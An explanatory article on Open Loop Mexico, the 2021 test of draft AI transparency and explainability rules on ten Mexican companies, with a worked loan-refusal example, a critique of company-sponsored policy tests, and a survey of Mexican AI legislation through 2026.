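# Open Loop Mexico: the test of AI transparency rules run by Facebook and C Minds

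## The programme, its partners and its method

Open Loop Mexico was a trial of proposed rules on telling people about artificial intelligence (AI) systems and explaining what those systems do. The rules had no legal force. From February to August 2021, ten Mexican companies that used AI tried them out and gave the organisers feedback. Facebook ran the trial as part of its Open Loop programme, with C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on technology and public policy, and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). INAI, the federal authority that then oversaw access to information and the protection of personal data, supported the trial. The report on the trial came out in August 2023. These dates and roles come from Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability*, a short summary on the website of Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021.

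The programme uses the term automated decision-making (ADM) for decisions that software makes about people with little or no human involvement. For example, an online lender uses ADM if its software scores and refuses a loan application without an employee looking at the case. It is still ADM if an employee merely clicks to confirm the score.

Transparency, in this setting, means telling the applicant that an AI system is in use, what it does and what data it relies on, such as income and repayment history. Explainability means being able to give an understandable account of how the system reaches its outputs, or how it reached a particular refusal. A lender can have either without the other. It can be fully open about its scoring software without knowing why an applicant scored badly, especially if the software learned patterns from past loans instead of following handwritten rules, or it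 can know the reason and not disclose it.

A policy prototype is a draft rule or guideline tested by the organisations it would apply to before any authority adopts it. For example, a prototype might require lenders to tell each refused applicant the main reasons in plain language. Policy prototyping would then mean having lenders try to comply with the draft, observing what happens, and using their experience to revise it or advise lawmakers.

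### Where Open Loop came from

Facebook announced Open Loop on 11 January 2021, weeks before the Mexican test began. The announcement, *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (Meta, 2021), appeared under the name of Norberto Andrade, the company's global policy lead for digital and AI ethics. It presented the programme as a consortium of policymakers and technology companies that would test laws and regulations before they were enacted. The name refers to a feedback loop between the people who write rules and the people who have to carry them out.

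Open Loop took its model from software development. It would have "alpha" phases to research and test different regulatory approaches, and "beta" phases to refine them before sharing them more widely. Participating companies would get training, toolkits, mentorship, technical help and direct contact with policymakers. In return, they would report what it was like to apply the draft rules to their own products.

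Two tests came before the Mexican one. From September to November 2020, ten AI businesses in Europe tried out a prototype law that required them to assess the risks of their AI applications. Facebook published the results on the day it announced the whole programme. The other test is the more useful comparison because, like the Mexican one, it dealt with AI transparency and explainability. Open Loop reported that twelve companies in the Asia-Pacific region took part from April 2020 to March 2021, in partnership with two Singaporean regulators. The prototype built on Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and its accompanying self-assessment guide, so the companies were testing a version of guidance that a government already endorsed.

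Open Loop describes its aim in Mexico as developing a governance framework and a practical playbook. Its summary does not mention a Mexican government text as the starting point, so it is more important to know who wrote the Mexican prototype.

### The partners

Facebook created Open Loop, and the Mexican test was one of Open Loop's programmes. Open Loop calls the test a "collaborative effort" between Meta, C Minds and the IDB, but its summary names no funder and gives no budget. Facebook launched and owned the programme, so it probably bore at least some of the cost. Under Open Loop's general method, the partners write the prototype together, but the summary does not identify whose lawyers or researchers drafted this one.

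C Minds took part through its Eon Resilience Lab, which dates from 2020. C Minds' *Strengthening Online Privacy and Security Guidelines Could Benefit Over 30Million Children* describes the lab's purpose as equipping people and institutions in Latin America for rapid technological change. It also describes C Minds as "designing and implementing" a later Open Loop programme in Uruguay, on technologies that protect privacy, with Meta and two Uruguayan regulators. The work may well have been divided similarly in Mexico.

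Claudia del Pozo's career fits that reading. According to her speaker's biography from the Wilson Center, *Claudia del Pozo*, she directed the area of C Minds that later became the separate Eon Institute, and coordinated "a sandbox for more transparent and explainable AI systems in Mexico". That description matches the Open Loop test. The institute opened in the summer of 2023, around the time the report appeared.

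C Minds wanted AI to be both responsible and more widely used, so it was not neutral on the subject. In Opinno's *How artificial intelligence can benefit everyone*, Cristina Martinez, who directed C Minds' AI for Good Lab, described the organisation's work as speeding up the understanding and adoption of new technologies for social benefit, through public policy, pilot projects and training.

The IDB, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, joined through fAIr LAC, its initiative for responsible AI in the region. In *fAIr LAC*, Cabrol, González and colleagues set out the bank's wish for a common understanding of what AI is, what it can offer, its risks and how to reduce them. IDB Lab, the group's innovation arm, describes fAIr LAC as an alliance of the public and private sectors, civil society and academia that seeks to influence both public policy and entrepreneurs.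 A test of draft rules on working companies suits that purpose well. fAIr LAC also lists the bank and C Minds among the leaders of its project in the Mexican state of Jalisco, alongside the state government and the university Tecnológico de Monterrey. Open Loop does not describe what the IDB's staff did in the 2021 test.

INAI's role is the least clear, which matters because INAI was the only Mexican public authority among the named participants. Open Loop credits it with "support" and adds that the partnership helped align the programme with national standards and priorities on transparency and data protection. This could mean that INAI commented on drafts, attended meetings or simply lent its name. Open Loop's summary lists all the organisations under one heading, "Partners & Observers", without separating partners from observers.

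INAI's annual report, which appears in the Cámara de Diputados' *Diario de los Debates* (2022), does not mention Open Loop in its pages on legal consultations, draft rules, international work and enforcement. Those pages cover October 2020 to September 2021, a period that includes the whole test. They record 151 consultations for the private sector, and even INAI's contribution to an IDB study of data protection authorities. INAI's support for the test may therefore have been light, or INAI may have reported it under another part of its work.

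"Policy prototyping", Open Loop's own term, describes what took place more exactly than "sandbox". A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting, normally run by a public authority, in which organisations test products or rules for a limited time, often with some relief from the ordinary law. Open Loop mentions no supervision of the ten companies by INAI and no relief from any legal duty.

### How an Open Loop test works

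The fullest account of the procedure is Open Loop's *How we work*, which mentions four steps but lists five. It is a general description, and its wording is later than the Mexican programme (one line refers to an American risk framework that Open Loop tested from late 2023), so the Mexican organisers may not have followed it in every detail.

The organisers begin by analysing the problem. They establish what stage the policy process has reached and what the regulator wants, which might be more innovation, stronger rights for users or lower compliance costs. They also identify the requirements that look unclear, costly or technically unworkable.

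Next they assemble the partners. Ideally, policymakers vet the results and give strategic guidance, academics supply expertise, civil society groups represent consumers and citizens, and companies do the testing. But Open Loop lists no university or consumer association for the Mexican programme, so C Minds came closest to representing people like the refused loan applicant.

In the third step, the partners write the prototype and two accompanying documents. The playbook is a practical guide that uses examples and further resources to show companies how to understand and comply with the draft rule. The organisers use the test framework to assess whether and how the prototype achieves its goals. If a lender fails to produce a usable explanation, the problem may lie in the rule or in the playbook.

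The companies then apply the prototype and playbook to their own products, and judge them on five points. In the loan case these would come out roughly as follows:

- Clarity: does the lender understand what the rule asks for, and what counts as an "explanation"?
- Effectiveness: do applicants who receive the explanation end up better informed, as the rule intends?
- Cost: how much staff time and engineering does compliance take, and what would an authority have to spend on enforcement?
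- Effect on different groups: does the rule weigh more heavily on a small lender than on a large bank, and does it serve applicants with little financial knowledge?
- Unintended consequences: do applicants learn to game the score, or does the lender drop a more accurate model because a cruder one is easier to explain?

A lender can answer the questions about clarity and its own costs from its own experience. It is much less able to judge what applicants understood or how the rule affected its competitors, so the organisers need evidence from outside the company on those points.

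In the last stage, evaluation, the organisers write up the results and add recommendations for policymakers. Meta described the procedure a little differently in January 2021, when the Mexican test was about to start. That version begins with writing the prototype and includes a separate stage in which participants improve the rules based on the test before the recommendations go out. It also lists only three questions for the companies: how clear, applicable and effective the rules are. The list of five may therefore be tidier than what the Mexican companies worked with.

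### What Mexican law already required

Mexico had no general statute on AI in 2021, but the ten companies had to obey the Federal Law on the Protection of Personal Data Held by Private Parties, which took effect on 6 July 2010. The law covered the whole private sector and required a lawful basis, such as consent, for the use of personal data (InfoLawGroup, *Mexico's New Data Protection Law*, 2010). It was still in force in 2020, the date of an edition from ICHITAIP, the transparency institute of the state of Chihuahua (*Ley Federal de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de los Particulares*, 2020). A new law of the same name replaced it on 21 March 2025, according to *Federal Law on the Protection of Personal Data Held by Private Parties* (2025), from Mexican Laws in English.

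The 2010 law gave people four rights over their data, which Mexican lawyers call the ARCO rights after their Spanish initials: access, rectification, cancellation and opposition. The refused applicant could therefore ask the lender for the personal data it held, have mistakes corrected, ask for the data to be deleted, or object to its use. If the lender refused or ignored the request, the applicant could turn to INAI.

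INAI could investigate and fine private organisations. In the year to September 2021, according to the annual report in the Cámara de Diputados record, it received 307 requests to protect these rights, up from 227 the year before, and 1,747 complaints about private organisations. It told 1,089 of the complainants that their case fell outside the law. It opened 104 formal verification proceedings and imposed fines of about 96 million pesos. It also found 191 breaches of the law's principle of information, the duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data. That duty is the closest thing in the 2010 law to a transparency rule, and many organisations were already failing to meet it before anyone proposed an additional one for AI.

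The statute contained little on automated decisions. The relevant rule was Article 112 of its 2011 implementing regulation, which applied when an organisation used personal data to reach a decision without any human assessment. The organisation had to tell the person concerned that this was happening. That person could then find out which personal data had been used, correct any that were wrong or incomplete, and ask for reconsideration through whatever procedure the organisation had set up.

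In 2021 the applicant already had a right to know that software alone had refused the loan, and to see the data behind the refusal. Article 112 did not require the lender to explain how those data had led to the refusal, so an applicant whose file was accurate would have learned very little. The article also did not apply if an employee weighed the software's score before deciding, however heavily the employee relied on it. The prototype was broader. It dealt with explainability as well as transparency, and it covered AI systems in general, including automated decision-making.

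## What the ten companies tested and what the report concluded

The companies tested a draft that the organisers called a Public Policy Prototype on the Transparency and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Systems, along with its playbook. The information below about the prototype, the companies and the recommendations comes from Open Loop's web summary of the results. The full report may contain details that the summary leaves out.

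### The prototype and the playbook

The prototype was not limited to ADM, so, unlike Article 112, it seems to have applied even to a lender whose employees read the score and then decide. Read literally, it also covered software that makes no decisions about people, such as a program that forecasts how much stock a shop will need. Explaining the forecast would do little for the shop's customers, so a sensible draft would exempt such systems or set lighter requirements for them. The summary does not show whether the prototype did so.

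Open Loop also does not reproduce the prototype's text or list its requirements. These can be partly inferred from the recommendations, which cover the reasons for a decision, the handling of data, and how a company should tell users about both. But Open Loop presents these points as outcomes of the programme, so they could be duties from the original draft or changes the organisers proposed after the test. The summary also omits details a company would have needed in order to comply, including whether it had to explain every decision or only those that someone questioned, how quickly it had to do so, and whether it could withhold trade secrets.

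The playbook was supposed to make the draft usable. Open Loop calls it "practical" but gives no sample of its contents. Companies probably needed such a guide more for explainability than for transparency. A company more or less knows what to write when it only has to announce that software is making a decision, but to explain the decision it has to work out which data mattered most and then put that into words a customer can follow.

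While the test was under way, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) carried a biography of Claudia del Pozo, then director of C Minds' Eon Resilience Lab. It described the Mexican work as the "world's very first public policy prototype for transparent and explainable AI systems". That claim is too strong, because Facebook had begun testing a prototype on the same subject in Asia-Pacific in April 2020 (a test later covered in a report by Gomes de Andrade, 2022). The biography also says that del Pozo had coordinated and co-written a National AI Agenda for Mexico with a coalition called IA2030Mx, so at least one person working on the test had already drafted proposals for Mexican AI policy.

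### The companies and their part in the test

Open Loop describes the participants only as ten Mexican companies that use AI. It does not name them, give their sectors or sizes, or explain how the organisers chose them. Facebook disclosed more about the participants in its European test. Its January 2021 announcement named and quoted six of the ten, including a digital health start-up and a telephone service for deaf people.

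Without these details, it is hard to tell what the Mexican companies' experience applies to. A wrong decision about a loan or a medical case can do serious harm, so people need an explanation more in those cases than when a shop's software recommends shoes.

Companies that "use AI" also differ in whether they built the system or bought it. A lender that built its own scoring software can examine how it works, but one that buys scores from a supplier may receive only a number, and could then explain a refusal only if the supplier cooperated. A rule that the first lender found easy to follow might be impossible for the second, and fixing that would mean changing the supplier's duties or the contract between the lender and the supplier. If all ten companies had built their own systems, the test would have missed this problem.

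Open Loop reports only that the companies tested the prototype and provided feedback. This could mean anything from a company's lawyer reading the draft and sending comments to a company redesigning its screens, showing them to customers and checking what the customers understood. Under the general procedure that Facebook had announced in January, companies were to apply a prototype to their own products. This suggests that they did more than read it, but does not establish that any customer saw a new notice.

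The summary also does not describe how the organisers recorded the companies' experience. Open Loop says that in the Asia-Pacific test it recorded participants' experience of receiving, handling and following the prototype. The Mexican organisers may have done something similar, with interviews or questionnaires, but the summary mentions neither. It quotes no company and does not give the number that found a requirement useful, confusing or too expensive. Readers therefore cannot trace the programme's advice to particular things the companies did or said.

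### Clarity, effectiveness and viability

Open Loop lists four items under "Main Findings & Recommendations", all worded as advice. The first is "Clarity and Effectiveness". In Open Loop's general method, clarity is a quality of the draft rule, but in the Mexican summary the advice is to communicate clearly so that users and other stakeholders comprehend the "internal workings" of AI systems. The summary leaves out whether the ten companies understood the prototype, which is what they were best placed to judge.

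The heading includes the word "effectiveness", but no results follow, such as how many users noticed a message, understood it or did anything differently because of it.

The "internal workings" are also hard for users to understand and may not be what they need to know. A refused applicant mostly wants to know what counted against the application. An explanation can provide that without describing how the software combines its data, and someone who understands the general design may still not know why a particular loan was refused. An auditor or a regulator would have more use for the workings. Open Loop mentions "users and stakeholders" together without distinguishing what each should receive.

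The second item is viability: Open Loop advises ensuring that the benefits of transparency and explainability outweigh the costs and effort of implementation. It gives no amounts in pesos, hours of staff time or comparison between companies, so the advice sets a condition for good rules but doesn't show that the prototype met it.

The condition is hard to apply because the company pays while much of the benefit goes to other people. A lender has to pay engineers to produce explanations, which applicants can use to catch a mistake in the file or to pay off a debt before applying again. The lender may also gain if clearer messages lead to fewer complaints, but if it counts only its own gains, it will explain less than it should.

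It also matters who weighs the costs and benefits, and the summary's wording leaves this open. Lawmakers could weigh them once, for everyone affected, and then set a duty that binds all lenders. Or each company could weigh them for itself and skip any explanation that did not seem worth the money, which would make the duty close to voluntary.

Companies face obstacles to transparency besides cost. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* surveyed and interviewed 59 builders with transparency expertise from a range of organisations, and found little motivation or incentive for transparency, low confidence in the existing tools for explaining AI systems, and difficulty providing meaningful information. These builders were not the Mexican participants, but if people with relevant expertise distrust the tools, a company could spend a lot on an explanation and still be unsure that it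 was true. Any assessment of viability should include that risk as well as the engineers' time.

### The advice on explanations

The other two items concern what a company should tell people and where. Under the heading "Comprehensive Explanations", Open Loop encourages companies to give "concise and easily understandable" explanations that cover the reasons for decisions and the details of data processing. It is hard for an explanation to be both comprehensive and concise. The obvious solution is to give everyone a short explanation and offer a fuller one to people who ask, though Open Loop does not spell this out.

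The last item is to build these messages into the "user journey", the steps a customer goes through in using a product. Open Loop suggests notifications, messages and visual aids. The applicant would then learn about the scoring software on the application form and read the reasons on the screen that shows the refusal, instead of searching for them in a privacy policy.

This emphasis fits the general approach of Open Loop, which says it combines policy prototyping with human-centred design. Its website also features Trust, Transparency & Control Labs, which brings policymakers, privacy experts and product creators together to apply design thinking to digital products. The advice is good, but the summary also says the messages should fit in "seamlessly", and people can easily overlook a message that doesn't interrupt them. That may be fine for a routine recommendation, but an applicant who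 has been refused ought to stop and read the message.

Most of this advice is for companies. In the summary, Open Loop does not ask Mexico's Congress or INAI to adopt the prototype, abandon it or change any particular clause. Companies could follow all of the advice on explanations without a new law, but lawmakers would still have to decide which parts to make compulsory.

### An illustration: explaining a refused loan

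This example and its figures are invented. Someone applies for a loan of 20,000 pesos through a lender's app. The software adds up points for facts about the applicant and approves anyone who reaches 600. This applicant scores 560.

The first message, which covers transparency, should appear on the form before the applicant sends it. It could read, "Software will decide on this application. It uses your income, your debts and your repayment record."

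To explain the refusal, the lender needs to find out what lowered the score. One method is to compare the applicant with the average approved customer, who in this example scores 630.

| Fact about the applicant | Points compared with the average approved customer |
|---|---:|
| Share of income already going on loan repayments | −40 |
| Late payments in the past year | −35 |
| Time in current job | −10 |
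| Time as a customer of the lender | +15 |
| Total difference | −70 |

The refusal screen could list the two main reasons: existing repayments take up 45% of the applicant's income, and the credit record shows two late payments in the past year. A simple bar chart could show how much each reason counted. The screen would also show where the data came from and offer buttons for correcting the data or asking for reconsideration. Article 112 already provided for correction and reconsideration, but giving the reasons at the moment of refusal would be new.

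The table also shows that with an average level of debt, the applicant would have gained 40 points and reached exactly 600, enough for approval. With an average record of late payments, the score would have risen only to 595. Even if the late payments turn out to be a mistake, correcting them will not be enough by itself, and the applicant is better off knowing that before spending weeks on a dispute.

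The arithmetic is this simple only because the software adds points. Software that has learned patterns from past loans might treat a late payment as serious for someone in a new job and almost ignore it for someone who has worked in the same place for ten years. The late payment then has no fixed number of points, so the lender has to estimate its influence. Two methods of estimation may rank the reasons differently, so even a short, clear explanation can be wrong.

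If the messages cost 300,000 pesos to build and last three years, a large lender that refuses 10,000 people a year spends 10 pesos per refusal. A small lender that refuses 500 people a year spends 200 pesos per refusal to comply with the same rule. A shared template, perhaps in the playbook, would help the small lender more than the large one.

Further detail soon becomes expensive if people have to write it. If a personal account of a refusal takes an employee half an hour and costs 100 pesos, the large lender would pay 1 million pesos a year to send one to every refused applicant. If it sent them only on request, and 3% of refused applicants asked, it would pay 30,000 pesos. This is a strong argument for explaining in stages, provided that applicants can easily ask for more.

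More detail can also make an explanation less useful to the applicant. Suppose the lender lists all 40 facts its software uses, with their exact weights. Most of them move the score by only a point or two, and the two that decided the outcome are hard to find in such a long list. The lender also has to revise the list whenever it updates the software, and dishonest applicants learn which answers to falsify.

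If the lender already has the name of the creditor and the date of each late payment on file, it can add them to the explanation with almost no effort. Without these details, the applicant may never notice that one of the payments belongs to somebody else. In this case, the extra effort is better spent on showing the applicant the data than on describing the "internal workings" of the software.

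## What a company-backed policy test can show lawmakers

Testing a draft rule on companies is useful mainly because lawmakers can still fix the rule easily before it binds anyone. If a draft requires lenders to give "the reasons" for a refusal, one lender may send two lines and another forty pages, and both may believe they have complied. Lawyers can spot that ambiguity by reading the draft, but they are less likely to foresee that a supplier will refuse to explain the score it sells, or that nobody at the lender knows which version of the software produced each refusal.

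Companies know such things about their own systems, but regulators mostly don't. Salma Jalife, president of the organisation Centro México Digital, made a related complaint in September 2026, when Congress was working towards a general AI law. She objected to writing rules before understanding the systems, models and algorithms they would govern (Navarrete Lezama, 2026, *Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional*).

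A trial might have helped with Mexico's May 2026 reform of its labour and copyright laws. The reform lets performers revoke their permission for uses of their voice and image, a right that the law firm Galicia criticises on practical grounds in *Reformas en materia de inteligencia artificial a la Ley Federal del Trabajo* (2026). If a few companies had first tried to withdraw one actor's voice from a finished AI system, Congress would have known what the right requires of them.

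### What the Asia-Pacific test found

Open Loop's earlier test in Asia-Pacific better shows what such an exercise can reveal. Open Loop first had each participant decide who an explanation was for, when that person would receive it, what it should achieve and what it would contain. A lender, for example, might write for a refused applicant who is reading on a phone and wants to know whether to apply again. This was a useful start because, according to Open Loop, companies mostly used explanation techniques to help their own engineers find errors.

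The participants used the prototype, a condensed version of Singapore's guidance, to explain how their systems reached results. Next they chose technical methods and built the explanations in code. Finally they designed the screens, fitted the explanations into their products and tested them with representatives of the intended audience. The organisers followed the work remotely through "missions", in which participants answered questions, did small tasks, uploaded short videos or gave interviews.

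The participants found the text clear but doubted they could act on it. They wanted practical instructions for each stage of designing, building and running an AI system. This is probably the most useful result for lawmakers, because an ordinary written consultation could easily have shown only that the text was clear.

Open Loop also judged the prototype effective because it made developers more aware of their responsibilities and helped them identify the main risks. This is a modest sort of effectiveness, since a developer can be fully aware of the risks and still produce an explanation that doesn't improve the customer's understanding.

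Building the explanations revealed four conflicts. An explanation could help people abuse the system, reduce accuracy, expose intellectual property, or disclose a great deal without helping anyone understand. The participants also discussed whether AI decisions should meet the same standard of disclosure as human ones. That principle doesn't settle how high the standard should be. If loan officers have never had to give reasons, a lender could use it to excuse its software from giving them, or Congress could use it to demand reasons from both.

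The Mexican companies may have run into the same problems, but lawmakers can only use what the organisers publish. Unlike the Mexican summary, the Asia-Pacific report names the participants and includes the prototype and its technical guidance as annexes, so readers can at least check which words the participants found hard to apply.

### Whose interests shape the draft

Meta designed the Asia-Pacific programme and was one of its twelve participants, and a Meta employee, Norberto Andrade, wrote the report. In Mexico, too, Facebook helped test rules for a technology central to its business, since it uses AI to select posts and advertisements.

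A company with a stake in a policy test can influence the outcome by choosing which rule to test, without falsifying any results. In a foreword to the Asia-Pacific report, Erin Egan, Meta's chief privacy officer for policy, describes "Why Am I Seeing This", a tool that gives users some insight into why a post or advertisement appears in their feed. A company that already has such a tool can easily accept a duty to put short messages in its products, which is roughly what Open Loop recommended in Mexico. It might be much less willing to accept a duty to open its systems to outside auditors. There is no evidence that Facebook steered the Mexican draft away from audits. But a test of one option reveals nothing about the options the organisers left out, and lawmakers may forget that those existed.

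The organisers also assess their own programme. Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*, the web summary of the first European test, calls the results "very promising". One of the five recommendations from the Asia-Pacific test is that policymakers should run more tests like it. That may well be good advice, but Open Loop has an interest in giving it. Its summary of the Mexican test mentions no outside evaluation.

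Still, companies advise governments even when there is no test, and usually leave less on paper when they do. *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA* (Castillo Vázquez, 2026) quotes President Claudia Sheinbaum as saying that a recent visitor from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had shared its views on regulation when asked. Nobody outside such a conversation can check the advice. Publishing a prototype together with the companies' responses would be a clear improvement, because critics could compare the evidence with the conclusions. The Mexican summary includes neither the prototype nor the responses, so this argument only weakly supports the Mexican test unless the full report includes them.

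A sponsor can also pay for a test and let others draft the rules, choose the participants and write the final report. That would remove most of the problem, and a sponsor that wants good evidence would give up little.

### What lawmakers can learn from ten volunteers

A test with ten companies can reveal a problem, but it is too small to rule one out. Suppose that one in ten Mexican companies using AI could not comply with the draft because a supplier keeps its software secret. If the organisers picked ten companies at random, the chance of including none with this problem would be 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%. With 50 companies, it would be about 0.5%. Larger tests are feasible, since Open Loop recruited more than 50 companies for its later programme on the European Union's AI Act.

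Companies that volunteer for a trial of AI transparency are not a random sample, because they probably have someone on staff who already thinks about the subject. Many others are further behind. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) points to companies that keep no inventory of their technology. A company that doesn't know where it uses AI can't tell its customers, and it is unlikely to sign up for a test that would expose this.

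Because the participants are well-prepared volunteers, lawmakers can learn more from their failures than from their successes. If they can't follow a rule, unprepared companies almost certainly can't either. The doubts participants expressed in Asia-Pacific are therefore fairly convincing, especially as they had expert help. If all ten Mexican companies had complied without difficulty, lawmakers would have learned much less about other companies.

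### Costs, customers and enforcement

The companies in a test also report their own burden, and they have reasons to misreport it. A company that expects a law may exaggerate its compliance costs to weaken the law, while one that wants to look responsible may understate them. Even an honest participant may miss some costs because the organisers have paid them. In Asia-Pacific, Open Loop provided mentoring, a technical guide and a software platform, which companies would not get for free under an actual law.

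But only the company knows how many hours its engineers spent, so nobody else can supply these figures. Organisers can make them more reliable by asking for time records as the work happens and by having several companies produce the same explanation. The Asia-Pacific results suggest that this is difficult, since Open Loop's first recommendation after a year-long programme was to develop good ways of estimating what explanations cost and what value they add. This kind of test seems more useful for identifying which costs companies face than for measuring them.

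Companies in a policy test may also not notice harm to the people who receive the decisions. According to Galicia, for example, the law and the courts used to protect everyone's right to their own image, but the 2026 reform on artists' voices and images reserves that right for performers. A trial of the reform with film studios and software companies could have gone smoothly without anyone noticing this change, because none of the participants would have lost anything.

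Organisers can include people affected by automated decisions, as Open Loop did to some extent when the Asia-Pacific participants tried their explanations on the intended audience. But those people were reacting to a finished design, so a refused applicant could comment on whether the screen made sense, not on whether software should be making the decision.

Digital rights groups are more likely than companies to ask whether a system should exist. R3D's *Transparencia Algorítmica* (2025), a general study by a Mexican organisation, bases transparency duties on international human rights law. It covers the limits and dangers of assessments and the conflict between transparency and trade secrets, and it follows a predictive system from the first idea to its suspension. A company with a product to sell has little reason to ask whether the product should exist, so a test that includes only companies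 will tend to start too late in that sequence.

The test also left out the public sector, so results from ten companies can't show how a draft would work in a ministry that uses software to decide who gets a benefit. Artículo 19's *Hacia una transparencia algorítmica* (2025) examines the constitutional and legal basis for algorithmic transparency in Mexican public bodies, including the rules on contracting for new technology. Lawmakers who want one law for companies and government would have to test it on both.

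Enforcement is the hardest thing to learn about from volunteers, because they have already decided to cooperate. Suppose a lender can save 300,000 pesos by not building the required messages, and has a 5% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed 6 million pesos, twenty times the saving, for compliance to be cheaper on average. Low odds of detection are realistic, given how few formal proceedings INAI opened against private organisations. A current Senate bill would allow fines in proportion to the effects of a breach and the benefit gained, according to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026). If the fine merely equalled the benefit, a lender that cared only about money would still break the rule.

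A voluntary test can show whether an inspector could catch a lender that breaks the rule, though not how such a lender would behave. The organisers could give the companies' notices to two outside inspectors and ask each to decide which ones comply. If the inspectors often disagree, the rule needs rewriting, whatever the size of the fine.

### Tests of an official text

The Asia-Pacific test examined existing guidance, and the Singapore authorities responsible for that guidance were partners in the test. If participants found a passage too abstract, Open Loop could recommend a change to it. Yeong Zee Kin, a senior official at both authorities, wrote a foreword endorsing the recommendation to back up written policy with practical design patterns. In Mexico, nobody had a comparable duty to respond to the results. INAI supported the work, but there is no sign that it had a text of its own to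 revise.

Starting from official guidance also partly limits what the sponsor can write. Open Loop summarised Singapore's guidance and turned it into the prototype, so it still chose what to emphasise and leave out. But readers can compare the prototype with the guidance, which isn't possible when the organisers write the first draft themselves.

But regulators have interests too. One stated goal of the Asia-Pacific programme was to promote wider adoption of Singapore's framework, and an authority that wants its guidance to spread will welcome hearing that companies find it clear. Both main partners therefore had something to gain from a good result, though to their credit they published the participants' doubts. The guidance was also voluntary, so the authorities' involvement did not solve the problem of enforcement.

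Since the Mexican test, Open Loop has based several programmes on official texts. In 2022 it tested parts of the EU's proposed AI Act with Estonian ministries and Malta's digital innovation authority, according to its *EU AI Act program*. *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping* lists an American programme on a federal framework for managing AI risks and a British one, begun in September 2024, on the competition authority's AI principles. The Mexican test looks weaker than these because its results had no obvious recipient.

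### What a public sandbox would add

A public authority can run the trial itself, as a regulatory sandbox. A lender might then try a new kind of notice without worrying about breaking the existing rules on notices, an assurance that Facebook and C Minds could not give. The authority can also ask to see records that a company would not give to Facebook, a possible competitor.

A sandbox can start without a draft rule. Its staff can watch several lenders explain refusals in different ways, see which explanations lead applicants to correct their files, and only then decide what to require. For a country with no general AI law, like Mexico in 2021, this is an advantage over prototyping. Once the organisers have written a prototype, participants mostly discuss how to improve it and are unlikely to propose a completely different approach. But a prototype lets companies work with exact wording,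 which a court will eventually have to interpret. A country could run a sandbox first to find out what is worth requiring, then a prototype to test how to phrase it.

A sandbox would still have some of the weaknesses of a company-backed test. The companies would be volunteers, and officials who work closely with them for months may come to see the problem as the companies do. The authority also needs enough skilled staff to supervise the work. An authority without them will find it more attractive to let a company organise and pay for a test, and to rely on that company's account of the results.

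### Mexican AI rules since the test

Open Loop's summary names no Mexican bill, guideline or authority that used the prototype, and it is unclear whether any did. Lawmakers could have borrowed from it without acknowledging it. Even a close resemblance between a bill and the prototype would be weak evidence of borrowing, because the idea of short, understandable explanations is common.

The report was less useful to lawmakers because it came out two years after the test ended, whereas Open Loop published the results of its first European test within about two months. By then ChatGPT had appeared, and lawmakers had a new set of AI systems to worry about.

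The prototype then lost its most likely public sponsor when Mexico abolished INAI, as part of the overhaul of access to information that Alpizar Vázquez (2025) discusses in *Datos abiertos en México*. INAI had been autonomous, but its data protection work passed to a ministry that answers to the president, the Secretariat of Anti-Corruption and Good Governance. The ministry inherited no obvious commitment to a test that INAI had only supported. Anyone who wanted to revive the prototype would also have to check it against the 2025 data protection law.

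Lawmakers were also getting ideas from other people. *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés et al., 2024) drew on two groups of Mexican experts, one of which included people the government had nominated to an international partnership on AI. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Mexico*, the Senate's AI commission held six thematic roundtables in 2024 and 2025, and a federal bill put out for discussion in April 2025 included transparency among its principles.

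In July 2025 the Senate commission published a working document for a general AI law. El Economista reports that it would ban cognitive manipulation and social scoring, put stricter controls on high-risk systems and impose transparency duties on limited-risk ones. The prototype's subject fits best in the last group, though a system that refuses loans might well count as high-risk. Congress would first have to amend Articles 3 and 73 of the constitution, then bring 17 other laws into line.

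The preamble to Senator Karina Ruiz's bill of February 2026, *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ruiz, 2026), lists transparency, privacy and non-discrimination among the things that need care. The bill would cover both government and companies and create a national AI agency, which could in principle run its own tests. It went to committee, and Congress had not approved it by late July. The Senate commission had said in April that it was ready to present its own bill, but the session ended without one reaching the floor.

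In August 2026 Gabriela Jiménez, a leading deputy of the governing party, Morena, proposed the change to Article 73 that would give Congress express power to legislate on AI, as Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026) reports. El Imparcial counted about 200 state proposals that month, 39 of them already approved, but only two states had defined AI. A company operating across Mexico could therefore face several sets of rules without knowing whether its software falls under them, and a test would quickly expose that kind of confusion.

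The senators and deputies who spoke at a September meeting disagreed about how much a general law should contain. Senator Rolando Zapata Bello wanted flexible principles, with self-regulation for some systems, while deputy Hugo Luna Vázquez preferred a short law followed by reforms in areas such as health and finance. A prototype could help with the many practical details that either approach would leave for later. But where companies regulate themselves, lawmakers would have even more reason to want independent evidence.

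Quadratín's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026) reports that by late November the Mexican Academy of Communication had made 58 proposals on a Senate bill, in a review involving 12 academics, and that the deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were preparing another bill. On 3 December Sheinbaum announced public forums on AI regulation, to be held in 2027 according to El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México durante 2027* (2026). Experts and legislators will discuss AI in schools, companies, public services and data centres. Congress had aimed to pass a general law by the end of 2026, but it is now unlikely to pass one before the forums begin.
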